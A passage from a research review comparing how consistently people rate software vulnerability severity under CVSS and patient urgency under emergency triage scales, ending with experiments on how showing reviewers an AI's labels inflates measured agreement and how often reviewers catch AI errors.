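Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original problems, mixed with two they had not seen. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band.

Of the ratings that changed, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. The instability also doesn't seem to come from a few careless people. About 68% of participants changed at least one of their two ratings, which is the share expected if every rating had the same 43% chance of changing, regardless of who gave it.

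Wunder and colleagues made the retest deliberately difficult. From each pair of similar vulnerabilities, they reused the one that people had disagreed about more, and they included both of the problems that were not strictly vulnerabilities. Participants changed their ratings of these problems about as often (26 of 59) as their ratings of the real vulnerabilities (25 of 59), so the two problems do not account for the result.

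If a person's two ratings of the same vulnerability match 57% of the time, we can estimate their accuracy with the method used for agreement between two reviewers. They choose the correct severity band in about 74% of cases, or fewer if they repeat some of their mistakes. An AI that does not share their mistakes can therefore match their ratings at most about 74% of the time. Reviewers who have the code and reproduce the flaw may be more consistent, but the survey could not test that.

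### Training and experience

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. None had scored anything with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory talk, they had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from the public descriptions alone, or three minutes each. According to Wunder and colleagues, the researchers left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying the right answer.

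The official scores came from the committee that maintains CVSS. On Attack Complexity, which has only two possible answers, the untrained students disagreed with the official answer 47% of the time, barely better than guessing. The security students and the professionals each disagreed with it 35% of the time. On User Interaction, each group of students disagreed with the official answer 45% of the time, and the professionals 28%. This was the only metric on which the professionals did significantly better than the security students.

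One of the 30 vulnerabilities was in a Windows program for editing fax cover pages, which would run an attacker's code if someone opened a malicious file. The study shows the answers of one person from each group. The security student and the professional each got one metric wrong, while the computer science student got all seven wrong and reported being confident. If Scope is Unchanged, the official score is 7.8, the security student's answers give 7.3 and the professional's give 8.4, all in the high band. The computer science student's answers give 5.0, which is medium. Across the experiment, most wrong answers were off by one step on the metric's scale, and the resulting scores were usually close to the official ones.

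The evidence on years of experience is mixed. Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, each extra year in security was associated with roughly 20% lower odds of error on User Interaction and Privileges Required, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. In Wunder and colleagues' larger sample, years of using CVSS made no difference. Participants did better if they consulted the official documents while scoring and if they knew what those documents said. About 30% had never read them, and 57% wrongly believed that the Availability metric covers access to data as well as the operation of the software. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in how well people scored.

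Wunder and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by Holm and Afridi in 2015, that compared people's ratings with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. The 384 participants each scored ten vulnerabilities with CVSS version 2, and 38% of their evaluations differed in severity from the database's. Version 2 had three severity bands instead of four, which should have made matching easier.

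All three experiments compare people's answers with an official one, which is itself an expert opinion. NIST (2022), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, noted that no ground truth has been available for CVSS, so the committee's experts maintain its formula using their own judgment. A professional whose answer differs from the official one has not followed the standard, but may still be right about how dangerous the vulnerability is.

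### Two published scores for one flaw

Vulnerability databases record the severity scores that organisations publish in practice. The international CVE programme authorises several hundred organisations, including software vendors, open-source projects and security companies, to assign identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities. These organisations can also publish their own CVSS severity scores, and analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have traditionally added another.

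Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, found 34,557 vulnerabilities published between 2015 and mid-2024 that two organisations had each scored. The organisations disagreed on at least one metric for 22,646 of them, or 66%. That share rose from 52% for vulnerabilities published in 2020 to 72% for those published in 2023. Most often they disagreed on a single metric, usually Availability.

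The NVD usually gave the higher score, but the pattern varied greatly between assigning bodies:

| Assigning body | Flaws with two scores | Same score as the NVD | Higher than the NVD | Lower than the NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 4,481 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| VulDB (vulnerability database) | 2,659 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Patchstack (website security) | 2,135 | 11% | 52% | 38% |
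| Cisco (network equipment) | 1,488 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Wordfence (website security) | 1,056 | 46% | 41% | 13% |

VulDB's scores are lower than the NVD's 95% of the time. This suggests that VulDB consistently interprets the metrics differently, since random mistakes would make some scores higher and others lower. Two VulDB analysts might agree closely with each other and still almost never match the NVD.

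Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, made a similar comparison with data up to January 2025. They found that 26,931 of 43,997 vulnerabilities (61%) had conflicting scores. Both teams used largely the same records, so this is not independent confirmation.

They also measured the size of the gaps. Their statistical model predicts that a vendor who disagrees with the NVD will score a flaw slightly lower than the NVD does. They interpret the model as showing that these vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure compares vendors with other assigning bodies, and the model's baseline is about 1.5 points below the NVD. The lower prediction is in line with what Miranda and colleagues found. A gap of one point is enough to move many flaws into another severity band.

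#### Matches that may not be independent

In the model, the odds of a mismatch were about eight times as high when the assigning body published first as when the NVD did, and nearly three times as high when a vendor did. An organisation that publishes second can see the first score, so some matches may be copies. The flaws that the NVD scored first may also have been easier to agree on. Either way, the matches in these databases do not show how often two organisations would agree if neither could see the other's score.

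Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved markedly since 2025. Before then, 48% of assigning bodies typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, compared with 16% afterwards. These figures count a vulnerability as a match if the NVD has not scored it, on the reasoning that people who use the database will take the only available score as agreed. Without that assumption, the earlier figure is 73%. The NVD acknowledged a growing backlog in 2024, and every flaw it leaves unscored raises the measured agreement. Descriptions did become more detailed after 2025, which may have helped, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement is real.

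#### One organisation, two answers

An organisation's own scores can also be inconsistent. For *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues searched the NVD for vulnerabilities with identical or nearly identical descriptions but different scores. They found 12,866 affected entries, about one in ten. Three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup program had the same description, word for word, but ratings ranging from medium to critical.

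Flaws with identical descriptions may still differ, because vendors often reuse a template. To check this, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang also required the flaws in each group to share the same type of weakness and the same product. For Microsoft's own scores, the number of groups with conflicting answers fell from 207 to 75, so template reuse explained most of the apparent contradictions. Those 75 were still 47% of the groups that met the stricter test. For Cisco's own scores, 10% of the groups that met it had conflicting answers.

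### Why the scores differ

Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six assigning bodies and seven other experts to explain conflicting cases. The most common problem in their examples was missing information. A vendor knows its own code, while the NVD's analysts usually work from a public description and sometimes have no working demonstration of the attack.

When a description leaves something out, NVD analysts may assume the worst. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares the NVD's ratings with those of HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. HackerOne had rated one flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as Low, for a medium score of 6.3. The NVD's analyst rated confidentiality and integrity High, explaining that the description listed no limiting factors, and this moved the flaw into the high band.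 NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) records a similar dispute over Attack Complexity. HackerOne had rated it High, but the analyst found no stated condition that would make the attack difficult and rated it Low, which raises the score.

In such cases the two organisations may agree about the flaw. One has scored what the attack does, while the other has scored what it might do, judging only from the description. Mistakes in submitted records can also make the scores differ, because the NVD then scores a different flaw from the one in the vendor's advisory.

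Some vulnerabilities can be exploited in more than one way, so a rater has to choose which attack to score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Cisco flaw that an attacker could exploit either through a race condition, which requires precise timing, or through an easier attack that only disrupts the service. Another organisation might reasonably depart from Cisco's practice and combine the ease of the easier attack with the worst harm that either could cause.

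Carrying out the attack does not settle every question either. The program runC starts containers, which are isolated environments for running software, and a flaw in it allowed an attacker inside a container to take over the host computer. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had built a working attack to score it. The analysts agreed with four organisations on six metrics, but not on the other two:

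| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Analysts who built the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

The analysts rated the privileges required as High because the attacker needs full administrative rights inside the container. Red Hat's ratings differ from theirs on both disputed metrics but produce the same score. Every source puts the flaw in the high band, so comparing only severity bands would show perfect agreement and hide their disagreement about who could carry out the attack and how hard it would be.

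### The defence from context

Canonical, Red Hat and SUSE each distribute a version of the Linux operating system, and an attack can be harder on one version because its distributor turns on a security feature by default. The analysts tested their attack on Canonical's version, which may be why they agreed with Canonical that the attack's complexity was low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when published scores differ, both can sometimes be right.

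Miranda and colleagues make the same argument with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that other companies had built into their products. The NVD gave it the maximum score of 10. The software company Wibu gave it 9.5 in a product where an attacker needed no credentials, and 8.6 in one where the attacker needed a valid certificate. Wibu's scores differ because the two products were not equally exposed. Manufacturers of industrial control equipment also disagreed with the NVD. They rated Attack Complexity High, which lowers the score, for 71 of 338 flaws, while the NVD did so for 15. The manufacturers may know of obstacles that the NVD cannot see, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer lower scores.

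CVSS allows for such differences through an optional environmental score, which adjusts the base score for a user's own systems. The base score, which all these studies compare, is supposed to describe what is constant about a flaw wherever it occurs, and under FIRST's specification it should not depend on who does the scoring. A vendor that includes the circumstances of its own product in the base score may give its customers better information, but it also makes the score less comparable with others. Companies rarely publish environmental scores, because these would reveal how their systems are protected, so the databases cannot show whether experts agree more once they have allowed for context.

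Differences in context don't explain the experimental results well either. Participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues all read the same descriptions, and the researchers had concentrated on three metrics for which the answers depend relatively little on the product's circumstances. Participants still split 60 to 40 on Scope. When the same people changed their ratings nine months later, they were rating the same descriptions. Differences in context justify some of the disagreement in the databases, but people also score vulnerabilities differently when the context is the same.

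The habits of particular organisations also affect how accurate automated ratings appear. Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing AI model, CVSS-BERT, to predict CVSS answers from vulnerability descriptions, and tested it separately on each assigning body's scores. On Wordfence's answers about User Interaction, accuracy was about 40% below the figure the model's developers had reported. A model that has learned the NVD's conventions will look much less accurate to a reviewer who follows Wordfence's than to one who follows the NVD's, even if its analysis of the flaws is the same.

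### Scoring systems that measure different things

Systems other than CVSS also rank vulnerabilities, but disagreement between systems is weak evidence of how far people agree. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Agreement between every two systems was essentially at chance level, with Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03.

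CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use it within the next 30 days. A severe flaw can attract no attackers, so the two scores can differ without either being wrong. Kappa also overstates the disagreement here, because Koscinski and colleagues divided both scales into ten equal parts and counted only exact matches. Almost all the exploitation probabilities fell near the bottom of their scale, while CVSS scores tend to fall in the upper half of theirs. Measures that compare only the order in which the two systems rank the flaws showed a weak to moderate relationship.

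The same confusion can arise between people. If one reviewer rates a flaw "high" because of the damage it could do, and another rates it "medium" because nobody is likely to exploit it, they may still agree on every fact. The distinction between potential damage and likelihood of exploitation is becoming more important in practice. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, has directed federal agencies to prioritize vulnerabilities by real-world risk, including evidence of exploitation and exposure, rather than by severity scores alone.

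### What version 4 of CVSS may change

CVSS version 4 addresses several of these problems. It drops Scope and divides Attack Complexity into two questions, one about the defences an attacker has to overcome and one about the conditions that must already hold on the target. After the release, the CVSS committee spent several meetings clarifying User Interaction and revised its guidance. Cross-site scripting was among the disputed cases.

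It is still unclear whether people now agree more often, because the studies by Wunder, Miranda and Zhang and their colleagues all looked at version 3. Clearer questions should help when raters have the same facts but read the rules differently. They will help less in disputes like the one between HackerOne and the NVD, where the description left out how much harm the attack could do.

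## How far clinicians agree on the urgency of a patient

Triage nurses train on a single scale that comes with practice cases and official answers, and hospital staff usually learn within hours how ill each patient was. Many people who score vulnerabilities lack these advantages, so studies of triage show how much they help raters agree.

### Nurses rating the same written cases

The ESI handbook gives an official answer for each practice case, so researchers can measure both reliability and accuracy from the same ratings. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 30 of these cases, translated into German, to 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals. The nurses worked alone for up to an hour and could consult a printed copy of the algorithm.

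Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, which is high by the usual standards, but only 59.6% of the ratings matched the handbook's key. The nurses under-triaged in 26.8% of ratings and over-triaged in 13.6%. They did worst on the most urgent cases:

| Official level | Number of cases | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 6 | 43% | 57% | not possible |
| 2 | 6 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
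| 3 | 7 | 73% | 13% | 15% |
| 4 | 6 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 5 | 63% | not possible | 37% |

After the test, 78% of the nurses were confident or very confident that their ratings were correct. Experience made little difference to accuracy. Nurses with more than five years in emergency care were right 59.3% of the time, and the others 60.5%.

Alpha can be high despite so many wrong answers because it penalizes near misses only lightly. Suppose nurses rate cases divided equally among the five levels. Each nurse is right 60% of the time and otherwise misses by one level, independently of the others. Two nurses would choose the same level in only 47% of cases. Yet if the penalty is the square of the distance between their ratings, alpha would be about 0.81, because their errors are small compared with the differences between the cases.

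The results for individual cases show that the Swiss nurses made the same mistakes, which the alpha of 0.78 does not show by itself. One case described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever. Only one of the 69 nurses chose the official answer, level 1. If the other 68 all chose level 2, two nurses picked at random would have agreed about this patient 97% of the time. An AI that gave the official answer would have disagreed with almost every nurse, and a panel of these nurses would have outvoted it.

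Jordi and colleagues suggest that in such cases, nurses with similar training may have learned the same mistakes, or the case may be too unclear to have a single right answer. They doubt that the patient with lung disease definitely needed an immediate lifesaving intervention. In another case, about internal bleeding, the German translation described the patient's stool with a phrase that normally means a healthy colour. Local rules can also conflict with the key. At least one of the hospitals requires a blood test before a psychiatric referral, and blood tests count as a resource, so a nurse there could follow the algorithm correctly and still choose a different level from the key.

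*Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index* (Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly the same result for 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Accuracy was 59.2% and alpha was 0.73. The nurses were right on 76.4% of medium-urgency cases but only 44.1% of high-urgency ones, and they rated adults more accurately than children (66.2% against 46.9%). Neither country nor experience affected overall accuracy. The nurses under-triaged 27.6% of cases and over-triaged 13.2%, according to JournalFeed's *ESI – Every Score Inaccurate*.

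Both studies took their cases from teaching material published by the same US government agency, so they are not fully independent. Any faults in the official answers could have lowered accuracy in both. Nurses may also do better with real patients. Jordi and colleagues cite studies in which an expert rechecked nurses' actual triage decisions and judged 77% to 94% of them correct.

Worster, Gilboy and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, measured even higher reliability in a randomized comparison. The ten nurses in the study already used the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which has five levels but does not require predicting resources. Five had three hours of training in the ESI, and the other five had a refresher course in the Canadian scale. All ten then independently rated the same 200 written cases from local hospitals.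 Weighted kappa, with squared penalties, was 0.89 for the ESI group and 0.91 for the Canadian-scale group.

These figures describe only reliability, because the trial had no reference standard. They also don't show the large difference between the two scales. A related coefficient for how well the two groups' ratings matched each other was only 0.58. A hospital could therefore switch from one scale to the other, keep its nurses in close agreement, and still change which patients they see first.

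Only one of the 200 cases was level 1. Worster and colleagues argued that including more would have raised kappa, since even untrained people can recognise a patient who is close to death. The Swiss results make this less certain, because the nurses there missed most of the level 1 cases, some of which were much less obvious. In *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, Yarnold (2014) re-analysed what appear to be Worster and colleagues' ratings with a different method, found only moderate reliability, and called the earlier estimates "untenable".

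### Why published kappas vary so much

*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of 0.46 to 0.91 for published ESI kappas. It cites a review, *Modern Triage in the Emergency Department* (Christ, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010), but the review's table lists both values under the Canadian scale. The 0.91 comes from the randomized comparison, and the 0.46 from Swedish nurses with no special training in the scale. The table's values for the ESI range from 0.68 to 0.89. On both scales, much of the variation comes from how researchers measured agreement.

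The choice of weights can make a large difference to weighted kappa. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) has a table comparing nurses' ESI levels for 1,505 children with a physician's. The levels matched for 53% of the children and were more than one apart for only 27 children. Ordinary kappa, calculated from that table, is 0.35, and weighted kappa is 0.50 or 0.66, depending on the weights. None of these values measures how the nurses did with the most urgent children in particular. Of the 129 children the physician put at level 2, the nurses put only 48 at that level.

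Christ and colleagues warn that weighted and unweighted kappas are not directly comparable, and it is not always clear which kind a study used. Their table lists a kappa of 0.80 from 351 ESI cases without marking it as weighted, while Worster and colleagues describe what seems to be the same result as weighted. In *Comment on Alquraini et al*, Mirhaghi (2015) discusses a Saudi study of the Canadian scale that reported a kappa of 0.871, although raw agreement at the five levels was only 52% to 61%. Mirhaghi attributes the gap to weighting, because weighted kappa hardly penalizes differences of one level.

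Alpha also depends on the mix of patients. The handbook spreads its cases almost evenly across the five levels, but real patients cluster in the middle. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) found that nurses in 21 Californian emergency departments put 61% of patients at level 3 and fewer than 2% at levels 1 and 5 combined. If the imaginary nurses who are right 60% of the time rated patients in these proportions, their alpha would fall from 0.81 to about 0.51 with no change in their skill.

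A mix of patients that lowers reliability can raise accuracy. The Swiss nurses did best on level 3 cases, so with the Californian mix of patients their accuracy would have been about 68% instead of 60%. A hospital with many level 3 patients could therefore report higher accuracy and lower reliability than a written test would show, even if its nurses were no different from those who took the test.

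Written cases also remove some disagreement, because every nurse reads the same facts and nobody misses a symptom by forgetting to ask about it. But they add some too, because nurses cannot see how the patient looks. In one study in the review by Christ and colleagues, 167 nurses using the Australian triage scale had a kappa of 0.42 on written descriptions and 0.56 on cases shown with photographs. In some studies of real patients, the second rater works from the first nurse's notes instead of examining the patient, and those notes contain only what the first nurse noticed and thought worth recording.

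Agreement also depends on who the raters are. The kappa of 0.80 on 351 cases was between a physician and a nurse who both co-wrote the study. *Reliability of the emergency severity index* (Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues, 2015) pooled 19 studies and found an average coefficient of 0.79, with higher agreement among experts than among other raters. In a study of the children's version of the Canadian scale, specially trained nurses agreed with each other more (kappa 0.51) than paediatric emergency physicians did (kappa 0.39).

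### Checking triage against later care

Instead of asking another expert, researchers can look at what care the patient went on to need. Sax and colleagues did this for 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 Californian departments, which belong to the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente, between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses drew up a list of treatments and events that indicate how ill a patient was. At the top were lifesaving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator. A wider group of critical interventions also included the same measures at a later time and certain emergency drugs. The clinicians then wrote rules for comparing each patient's record with the nurse's rating:

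| Nurse's rating | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | not possible | fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical intervention |
| Level 2 | a lifesaving intervention within an hour | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| Level 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| Level 4 | two or more kinds of resource, a hospital admission or any intervention on the list | no resources |
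| Level 5 | any resource, a hospital admission or any intervention on the list | not possible |

By these rules, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%, so about a third of the ratings were wrong. Nurses had given level 1 or 2 to 66% of the patients who went on to have a critical intervention (the sensitivity for critically ill patients). The patients they missed included some with septic shock, rated level 3, and some with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, rated level 4.

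After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that nurses were 18.5% more likely to under-triage Black patients than white patients. If many nurses share a bias like this, it does not lower the agreement between them.

The overall error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Sax and colleagues counted only the errors they considered meaningful, such as giving level 2 or 3 to a patient who used no resources before going home, nurses made an error in about 8% of visits instead of 32%.

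Some of the other "errors" were probably correct ratings. The hospitals' records did not consistently show simple procedures such as stitching a cut, which the ESI counts as a resource, so a nurse who correctly gave level 4 to a patient who needed stitches might appear to have over-triaged. A nurse might also choose level 2 for a patient with a sudden, severe headache because it could be bleeding in the brain. If a scan is clear and the patient goes home with tablets, the patient has used only one resource and the rating counts as over-triage, even though the nurse had to judge the risk before the scan.

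Hindsight can also create apparent under-triage. Concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, was the drug that most often led the rules to move a patient from level 3 to level 2. It accounted for almost 12,000 visits, and more than half of these patients were taking drugs that lower blood sugar. Some may have been well when the nurse saw them and become ill while they waited. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot fully allow for patients who deteriorate unexpectedly.

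The eight clinicians who wrote the rules refined them on more than 400 records, then tested them on 200 others. They reviewed these 200 without seeing the computed results, and agreed with the rules 96% of the time. Their agreement shows that the computer applied the rules as they intended. It is weaker evidence that the rules identify urgency correctly, because the clinicians were checking their own rules.

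#### When the rating affects the outcome

Later care is an imperfect reference standard because it depends partly on the triage rating. A patient rated level 2 gets a bed quickly, and a doctor may order blood tests and a scan as a precaution. Those count as two kinds of resource, so the rating looks correct. If the nurse had chosen level 4, the same patient might have gone to an area for minor problems, had one test and gone home, and that rating would have looked correct too. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that triage levels influence doctors' use of resources, including whether they admit patients to hospital.

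The influence can also make a good rating look bad. If a nurse recognises a serious infection and chooses level 2, early treatment may keep the patient out of intensive care. A researcher who uses intensive care admission as the reference standard would then count the patient as over-triaged.

In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025), Sax, Warton and colleagues applied their rules to 5,929 patients who had a severe heart attack, a tear in the wall of the aorta or bleeding around the brain. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Doctors ordered a chest scan for patients with a torn aorta after about 46 minutes if the nurse had under-triaged them and 37 minutes if the nurse had rated them correctly. This fits the idea that ratings affect care, but unusual symptoms may make some patients harder both to triage and to diagnose.

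For heart attacks, the time to order the first tests differed by less than a minute. Triage nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol to arrange a heart tracing quickly, which probably matters more than the urgency level they assign. How much a rating affects the outcome therefore depends on the condition and the hospital's other procedures.

Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of these patients' records and agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels that the rules had assigned. Many of the patients had rightly received level 1, some because an ambulance crew had already diagnosed a heart attack. They quickly left for treatment elsewhere in the hospital, before any critical intervention in the emergency department, so the rules labeled them as over-triaged.

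#### Other standards and newer studies

Hinson and colleagues relied on physicians' hindsight instead of fixed rules. At a hospital in Brazil, the treating physician gave each patient a second ESI level at the end of the visit, knowing what had happened. With the levels grouped into high, medium and low urgency, the nurse and physician disagreed in 17% of 96,071 visits. However, the nurse's level had guided the patient's care, and the researchers describe no step to hide it from the physician, so anchoring on it may have raised the agreement.

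Death and intensive care admission are easier to verify, but they do not measure urgency directly. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes but go home the same evening. Someone with terminal cancer may die in hospital a week after coming in with a problem that could wait. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* that urgency has no generally accepted reference standard.

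A review combined 27 studies with 510,777 patients. The ESI identified about 82% of the patients who died within a short time, and a similar share of those who went to intensive care. This is higher than the 66% in the Californian records, but that figure covers different outcomes, including the need for certain drugs. Sensitivity for death varied widely between the studies in the review, from 46% to 100%.

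Patients with the same level can also face different risks. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 emergency stays at one US hospital, using death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours as the outcome. Patients aged 80 or over had about twice the risk that would be expected from patients aged 18 to 64 with the same ESI levels. Two nurses could therefore agree that an 85-year-old and a 30-year-old are both level 3, even though the older patient is in much greater danger.

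The handbook has changed since most of this research was done. In *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023), the Emergency Nurses Association announced a fifth edition, noting that triage accuracy varies widely. The new edition clarifies the decision points and discusses how bias affects ratings. Sax and colleagues caution that their results do not apply to the new edition and call for studies of whether it improves accuracy. Even the 2025 and 2026 papers on Californian patients and older patients use data from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show whether it does.

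### Patient urgency and vulnerability severity

Training and a fixed scale seem to prevent large disagreements. The nurses and the physician who rated 1,505 children differed by more than one level for fewer than 2% of the children. By contrast, the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues split about 60 to 40 on Scope. But one-level differences are still common in triage, and clearer instructions cannot remove them all, because people using either scale have to make predictions.

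Outcomes are more useful in medicine than in software security because they usually come sooner and staff record them routinely. A dangerous software flaw may go unused for years because no attacker has noticed it. In both fields, the rating can also change the outcome. If a maintainer quickly fixes a flaw rated critical, attackers may never exploit it, and someone looking back could wrongly conclude that the rating was too high.

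Hospitals also keep records of patients whom nurses rated as less urgent, so Sax and colleagues could count the critically ill patients whom nurses had missed. Reviewers of AI-reported flaws have no such records.

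## Experiments that show reviewers the AI's rating first

Experiments can give some idea of how often reviewers adopt the AI's rating instead of judging for themselves, which an agreement rate cannot show. Researchers can show the AI's answer to some people, hide it from others and compare the two groups' decisions. They can also show everyone an answer and make some of the answers wrong. The second design measures how often people catch mistakes, but not how they would have done without the AI.

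### Scoring an AI against labels it influenced

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how an AI's score changes when the people checking it have seen its answers. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They took 200 quotes from group conversations about the Covid-19 pandemic in New York. The task was to mark which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did the task first.

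The human labels came from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. Schroeder and colleagues count 410 of them in the full paper, although their abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. Together they produced over 7,000 annotations, including some for repeat experiments with another AI model and with conversations from Boston. In the main experiment, five people labelled each quote under each of four conditions, and nobody took part in more than one condition:

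- The control group saw only the quote.
- A second group also saw GPT-4's labels in a line that began "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same line, with a note that the tags came from AI.
- A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the five people had also chosen. The ranges in the table cover the three groups that saw suggestions.

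| People who had to choose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Six in ten of GPT-4's labels failed to get majority agreement when people worked alone, compared with fewer than two in ten when people had seen the labels. The formula for adopted ratings predicts this increase in agreement if the majority had simply adopted GPT-4's label in 68% to 78% of cases.

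Schroeder and colleagues then scored the AI as a developer would, using the majority's labels as the reference standard. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the AI's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the AI found. A perfect score is 1. If an AI gives a label to 10 quotes, is right about 6 of them and misses 4 others that should have it, both shares are 60% and F1 is 0.60.

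| Model | F1 against people who worked alone | F1 against people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Each model's labels were the same in both columns, and only the reference standard changed. People had reviewed every label in that standard. A developer with only the right-hand column would have reported 0.79 for a model that scored 0.47 against independent human labels.

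The increase was largest where the model and the unaided group had disagreed most. For quotes about health education and support from community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For quotes about life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 either way, since people working alone already agreed with the model. This is a problem for validation because the inflated scores hide the categories where the AI and people working independently disagree.

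The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations from the labels. People working alone found only 4 quotes in which a speaker based health decisions on data, which made this theme the rarest of the personal motivations. People who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19, which made it tied for second most common.

Having several reviewers for each case doesn't protect against the AI's influence if they all see the same suggestion. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them. A developer could easily mistake this unanimity for reliability. Schroeder and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators is a good sign in this situation only if the AI understands each theme better than they do.

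#### Speed and confidence

The suggestions did not save time. People in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 for those with Llama's. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. Experts may benefit more. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that experts who extracted details of events from texts adopted the AI's answers 60% of the time and spent 25% less time on the extraction.

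People who saw suggestions felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers than the control group. But the two groups did not differ significantly on test questions of basic understanding, which had answers that nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on. People who saw suggestions also still read the quotes, since they should have failed more of the test questions if they had been accepting labels blindly.

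The effect may be smaller among professional reviewers of software flaws, because many of the quotes in this experiment allowed more than one reasonable answer, and crowdworkers agreed only weakly to moderately in a trial beforehand. Someone who is unsure whether a theme applies has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues say that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that specialists might behave differently. The experiment also cannot show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because the themes had no official answers.

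### How often people catch the AI's mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a sentence giving the AI's value for a particular year and category of emissions, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually written the values themselves so that they could control the errors, which they modelled on real mistakes by language models.

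Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would have been right 43% of the time, and one who rejected everything 57%. Actual accuracy was 66% to 68%. How often people caught an error depended on its type:

| Error in the AI's value | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as a confused digit | 82% |
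| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that the task's rules exclude | 31% |

Participants could find the first two types by looking carefully at the table, but to find the third they had to understand the rules, which appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a severity rating by reproducing the flaw will probably notice if the AI has described the wrong part of the program, but may well accept a wrong answer about Scope, on which CVSS users often disagree even without an AI.

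We can't attribute the 31% entirely to deference to the AI, because participants also seem to have had trouble with the rules themselves. In another table, the AI's value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two accounting methods. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most rejected a correct suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

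#### Effort, pay and attitudes

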